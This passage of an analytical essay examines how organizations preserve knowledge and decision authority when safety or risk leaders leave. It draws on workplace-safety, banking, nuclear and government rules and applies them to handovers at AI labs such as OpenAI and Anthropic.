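The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, advises companies to conduct handovers face to face, using both speech and writing. It says the outgoing and incoming person should both be responsible for making sure the information is understood. HSE also advises companies to work out in advance what the incoming person needs to know and to allow enough time to communicate it.

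The HSE also notes that handovers are riskier when maintenance is unfinished, when someone has switched off safety systems, when a person is returning from a long absence, or when an experienced person hands over to an inexperienced one. Piper Alpha had unfinished maintenance. Daniel was new, and his lab's test had a known fault, which is similar to a safety system that doesn't fully work.

The list helps save time because a company does not have to treat every handover as equally risky. A reviewer going on vacation in a quiet month could leave a short note, while one who leaves permanently two weeks before a release might need several long meetings.

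The guidance is sensible, but nobody seems to have measured how much it reduces accidents. It is also easy to follow without passing on anything useful. An operator who writes "all normal" in the log every evening has completed a written handover, and the entry "no open objections" in Daniel's file was much the same. A better form would have departing people say what they are least sure about, since "nothing" is harder to defend than "all normal".

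### The UK rule for senior bankers

UK rules come close to requiring banks to arrange a handover between leaders. Under SYSC 25.9 of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, a bank must take all reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information they could reasonably expect to need to do the job well, including information about unresolved rule breaches and regulators' concerns. The duty also applies when an existing senior manager takes on different responsibilities, so it covers some reorganizations. The bank must have a policy on how it complies and keep records of what it did.

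In its guidance, the Financial Conduct Authority asks that handover material be useful and include judgments and opinions as well as facts and figures, along with a view of which problems are most urgent. It expects departing managers to contribute where practical.

The bank is responsible for the handover, which matters when the predecessor can't help. When the head of Credit Suisse's Prime Services Risk unit died in an accident, a rule requiring departing heads to write a handover note would not have helped. A bank that kept its handover material up to date all year would still have had something to give the next head.

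There is little evidence on whether the rule works. The regulator does not appear to have published figures on how many banks comply, or to have compared new managers who got good material with those who did not. It is also much easier for a bank to prove that it handed over a file than that the file was useful.

The biggest drawback of written handovers may be that legal risk discourages candor. If a departing risk chief writes "I think our model understates losses on this client", a regulator or a court could later read it. The bank's lawyers may prefer "the model is under review", which is true, but the successor would learn almost nothing from it. This effect is likely but has not been measured. The risk chief could share the missing details in conversation, but the bank would then depend on the successor to remember them.

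### Scoring the risk of losing someone

All of these methods start when someone is about to leave. The nuclear industry also has a way to decide in advance whose departure would hurt most. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US power company owned by the federal government, developed it when many of its staff were nearing retirement, and the International Atomic Energy Agency published it for other countries' plants in 2006. Managers give each person two scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

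risk of knowledge loss = how soon the person may leave × how hard they are to replace

On the first scale, a 5 means the person will probably leave within about a year, and a 1 means they will probably stay for more than five years. On the second scale, a 5 means the person's knowledge is critical, undocumented and specific to the plant, and a replacement would need three to five years to learn it. A 1 means the plant could easily hire someone who already has that knowledge.

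Suppose an engineer plans to retire in ten months, which scores 5. Her knowledge of the cooling system is only partly written down, and a successor would need about three years to learn it, which scores 4. The product is 20, and scores of 20 to 25 call for immediate action, so the plant hires a successor now and has them work together. If a colleague learns enough to lower the second score to 3, the total falls to 15.

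The method suits retirements much better than resignations. If Ruth is 35 and has never mentioned leaving, her manager would give her 1 for departure and 5 for replacement. Multiplying these gives 5, which is in the lowest band, so she would be a low priority even though she could still resign. A clerk who is leaving next month but whom the lab can replace in a week also scores 5.

At a company like OpenAI, managers could avoid this problem by assuming that anyone in a risk post might leave within a year. That would fit how long its recent former heads of preparedness stayed in the job. Everyone would then score 5 on the first scale, so the ranking would depend only on how hard each person is to replace.

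Scoring takes managers a few hours a year, but acting on the scores costs money, so a manager who can't afford to train a successor has a reason to give a 3 instead of a 5. The scores help an organization find where it could lose knowledge, but someone still has to pass that knowledge on. No published comparison seems to show that plants using the scores lose less knowledge than other plants.

### Overlap and deputies

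The simplest way to preserve continuity is to have the old and new leaders work together for a while. US nuclear inspectors overlap for about three months, and incoming audit partners often shadow the outgoing ones. None of the studies discussed here compares leaders who had an overlap with leaders who did not. The argument for overlap is that successors would otherwise miss things they need to know. Dowell, for example, saw process managers take over without knowing what a safeguard was for.

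Employing the outgoing and incoming risk leaders at the same time costs roughly one extra salary for the length of the overlap. OpenAI advertised its preparedness job at $550,000 a year, so a two-month overlap would cost about $92,000. This is probably small compared with the losses from a mistaken release or an unnecessary delay. Finding a successor in time is harder, since someone who resigns may leave within weeks.

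During an overlap, the outgoing and incoming leaders both need to know which of them makes the decisions. Credit Suisse's two co-heads of Prime Services each thought someone else was responsible for swaps with US clients. A lab could set a date on which authority passes to the new leader and have the old leader only advise after that. Otherwise the new leader may spend two months in meetings without making any decisions.

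A trained deputy also helps when a leader leaves without warning. If a leader and a deputy each have a 50 percent chance of leaving within a year, and their departures are independent, the lab has a 25 percent chance of losing both. But their departures may not be independent. A deputy who agrees with a leader's reasons for resigning might resign too, and a reorganization could remove both posts at once.

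The deputy also needs practice making decisions. Daniel could have spent a year as Ruth's deputy and learned only how to prepare her slides. If he had written down his own decision on each model before hearing hers, they would have discovered their disagreements while she was still there. This small version of Kahneman's noise audit would have taken Daniel perhaps a day per release. It would have been of little use to the lab if he had written down what he guessed Ruth would say.

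March's simulation suggests that always promoting the deputy brings in less fresh judgment than hiring from outside. The lab could hire an outsider and keep the experienced deputy to teach the new leader, but a deputy disappointed at being passed over may leave.

### Limits on how long a post stays empty

Some governments limit how long temporary cover for a senior manager can last. UK financial rules have let someone fill in for an absent senior manager for up to 12 weeks without the regulators' approval. Silicon Valley Bank, which these rules did not cover, left its risk post empty for about eight months. Recruiting and approving a senior manager often takes longer than 12 weeks, and in 2025 the UK regulators proposed loosening the rule so that a bank would only have to apply for approval of a permanent successor within that time.

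The US Federal Vacancies Reform Act covers senior government posts that require Senate approval. When one becomes vacant, the "first assistant", or deputy, takes over by default. An acting official can usually serve for 210 days, with extensions in some cases.

When the time limit on an acting official runs out, the post can remain vacant. The agency can often delegate most of the duties to the same person, who carries on without the word "acting" in their title. A lab with a similar limit could likewise give the duties of a vacant risk chief post to a committee and report that it had no vacancy.

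A stricter rule would restrict decisions while the post is empty. For example, a lab could bar itself from loosening a threshold or releasing a model near one until the post is filled. The people who want the release would then have a reason to fill the post quickly, but also to fill it with whoever is available, as Credit Suisse did when it chose a sales manager to run a risk unit.

### Staggered and long terms

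An organization can also stagger appointments so that experienced people do not all leave together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners with five-year terms, and one term ends each year.

If all five terms ended on the same day instead, and nobody was reappointed, the average experience over time would still be 2.5 years per member. But just after each change, no member would have any experience on the commission, while with staggered terms four members would have between one and four years.

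Staggering terms takes almost no effort, but it makes a quick change of direction harder when the whole group has gone wrong. It also preserves continuity only when members leave on schedule. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Nuclear Regulatory Commission member Christopher Hanson about four years before his term was due to end. For OpenAI's one-year advisory terms, staggering would help only if enough members stayed for a second year.

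Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, relies on long terms for its directors to preserve continuity. Hyman Rickover ran it for more than thirty years. When he left in 1982, the government set his successors' term at eight years, and Congress later made that term law. The director is a four-star admiral who also holds a senior post in the Department of Energy, which makes it difficult for either the Navy or the department to push the director aside.

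An eight-year term is long enough for a director to see the results of many decisions. A director who approves a reactor change in the second year will probably still be in the post when the first ships with that change return from long deployments. With a one-year term, a successor would have to deal with the consequences.

But directors do not always serve the full term. Of Rickover's first six successors, four served for about eight years. John Richardson left after less than three, in 2015, to become head of the Navy. The program kept its safety record, which suggests that its safety does not depend on the director alone.

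An eight-year term would make a bad appointee harder to remove, as it would have with Silicon Valley Bank's first risk chief, who lacked the experience for the job. It could also give a lab a false sense of security if the leader keeps the title for eight years but stops attending the meetings where people discuss difficult cases. An AI lab could hardly promise anyone eight years today, since few of the leading labs are much older than that.

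### Reviewing a departure as a safety change

Factories usually review a new valve or a different chemical before they use it. British nuclear regulators apply the same idea to changes in organization and staffing. Operators of licensed nuclear sites must control any such change that could affect safety and classify it by how much harm it could do. Changes that could do serious harm get a fuller assessment before they happen.

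The operator first needs a list of the posts and skills needed to run the site safely. When someone proposes to cut or move a post, an assessor asks who will take over each duty, whether they know how to do it, and what happens during the transition. If Ruth's lab had done this, someone would have noticed that nobody else knew how the release limit had been set.

This kind of review is especially useful when several changes come at once. In July 2026 the head of safety systems and the first chair of the Safety Advisory Group left OpenAI, and the head of preparedness moved to other work around the end of the month. An assessor looking at all three changes together could have asked which remaining staff remembered why OpenAI accepted particular safeguards in 2025, even if each change might have looked manageable on its own. OpenAI may have asked this internally without saying so, as companies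 rarely publish such discussions.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended reviews like these after Texas City, but it did not show that plants which already had them suffered fewer accidents. The reviews take time, which can be a problem when a company has to act quickly, such as when removing someone for misconduct. Managers can also avoid them by splitting a large reorganization into small changes and rating each one as minor. If a review begins after the company has announced the change, the reviewers will probably conclude that the change is safe.

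### What AI labs and laws require

AHRQ PSNet's *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) notes that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires a standard handover. By contrast, none of the main company policies and laws appears to require a handover, a named deputy or a limit on vacancies for the people who decide whether to release AI models.

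| Document | Closest requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Anthropic maintains the position of Responsible Scaling Officer | Who acts while the post is empty, and what the next officer receives |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI records why it accepts a risk and when that reasoning might no longer hold | Who explains the record to a new reader |
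| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | The training team writes a safety case and answers a written dissent | Who takes over a case when its owner leaves |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Whether the framework covers changes of staff |
| EU code of practice | Companies assign responsibility for serious risks and provide enough resources | How responsibility passes from one person to the next |

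Anthropic's promise to maintain the officer's position implies that it will fill a vacancy, but the company has set no deadline for doing so. A delay could matter a good deal, because the officer and the chief executive together give final approval to the company's risk reports and decide what to do with its models as a result. The policy does not state whether the chief executive could decide alone while the officer's post is empty.

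Anthropic has a backup for another of the officer's duties, receiving reports of policy breaches. Staff can report a breach to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, so they would still know where to send a complaint if the officer left. The policy has no equivalent arrangement for approving a model.

An outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. If Anthropic adopted a handover rule, this review could be a good way to enforce it. Without one, Anthropic could pass the review even if a new officer had started that year with no records from their predecessor.

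OpenAI assigns legal responsibility under its Frontier Governance Framework to two companies, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU. The companies remain liable when individual staff leave, but they can be liable for a decision years after everyone who understood it has left.

The same framework lists who may propose changes to it, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. OpenAI does not appear to have named a new head of preparedness since Scandinaro left the post in July. Because the others can still propose changes, the vacancy does not block updates, but the framework can also keep operating without anyone having to fill the post.

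OpenAI's safety-case guidelines of September 2026 would produce the best records. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary by 卜, describes the procedure. Before a major training run starts or continues, the training team writes an argument that it is safe. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run.

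A new reviewer who read both documents would see the doubts as well as the conclusion, which Daniel did not. The procedure takes a second expert's time for every case. It could become a formality if dissenters raise only mild objections that the team can answer in a paragraph, as they may well do if they have to work with that team next month. One way to check would be to count how often a dissent changes the plan.

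The guidelines also cover incident investigations and technical safeguards, such as live monitoring of models. They do not appear to include a step for passing a case to a new owner. OpenAI is working on a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practice, so it could still add such a step.

The safety-case program lost a co-lead in the fall of 2026, when OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang and two other safety employees, Korbak and Balesni. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes the dismissals as abrupt. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI dismissed the three over the handling of sensitive information, and companies usually cut off access at once in such cases, which rules out a normal handover. The letter is the employees' own account and does not describe how OpenAI passed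 on their work. With handover notes kept up to date throughout their employment, OpenAI would have needed much less from them on their last day.

The two legal texts leave the details to companies. Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer must publish a framework that covers its internal governance and must review it at least once a year. The law does not list handovers among the required contents, but it penalizes a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. So if OpenAI or Anthropic promised in its framework to fill a vacant risk post within 90 days, California could enforce that promise, which may discourage companies from making one.

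The EU code of practice is voluntary, though companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking the most serious risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and information. A regulator could argue that a company fails to do this if it leaves one of these jobs empty for ten months, or if a new risk chief gets no access to earlier decisions. The company could reply that a committee had the responsibility all along.
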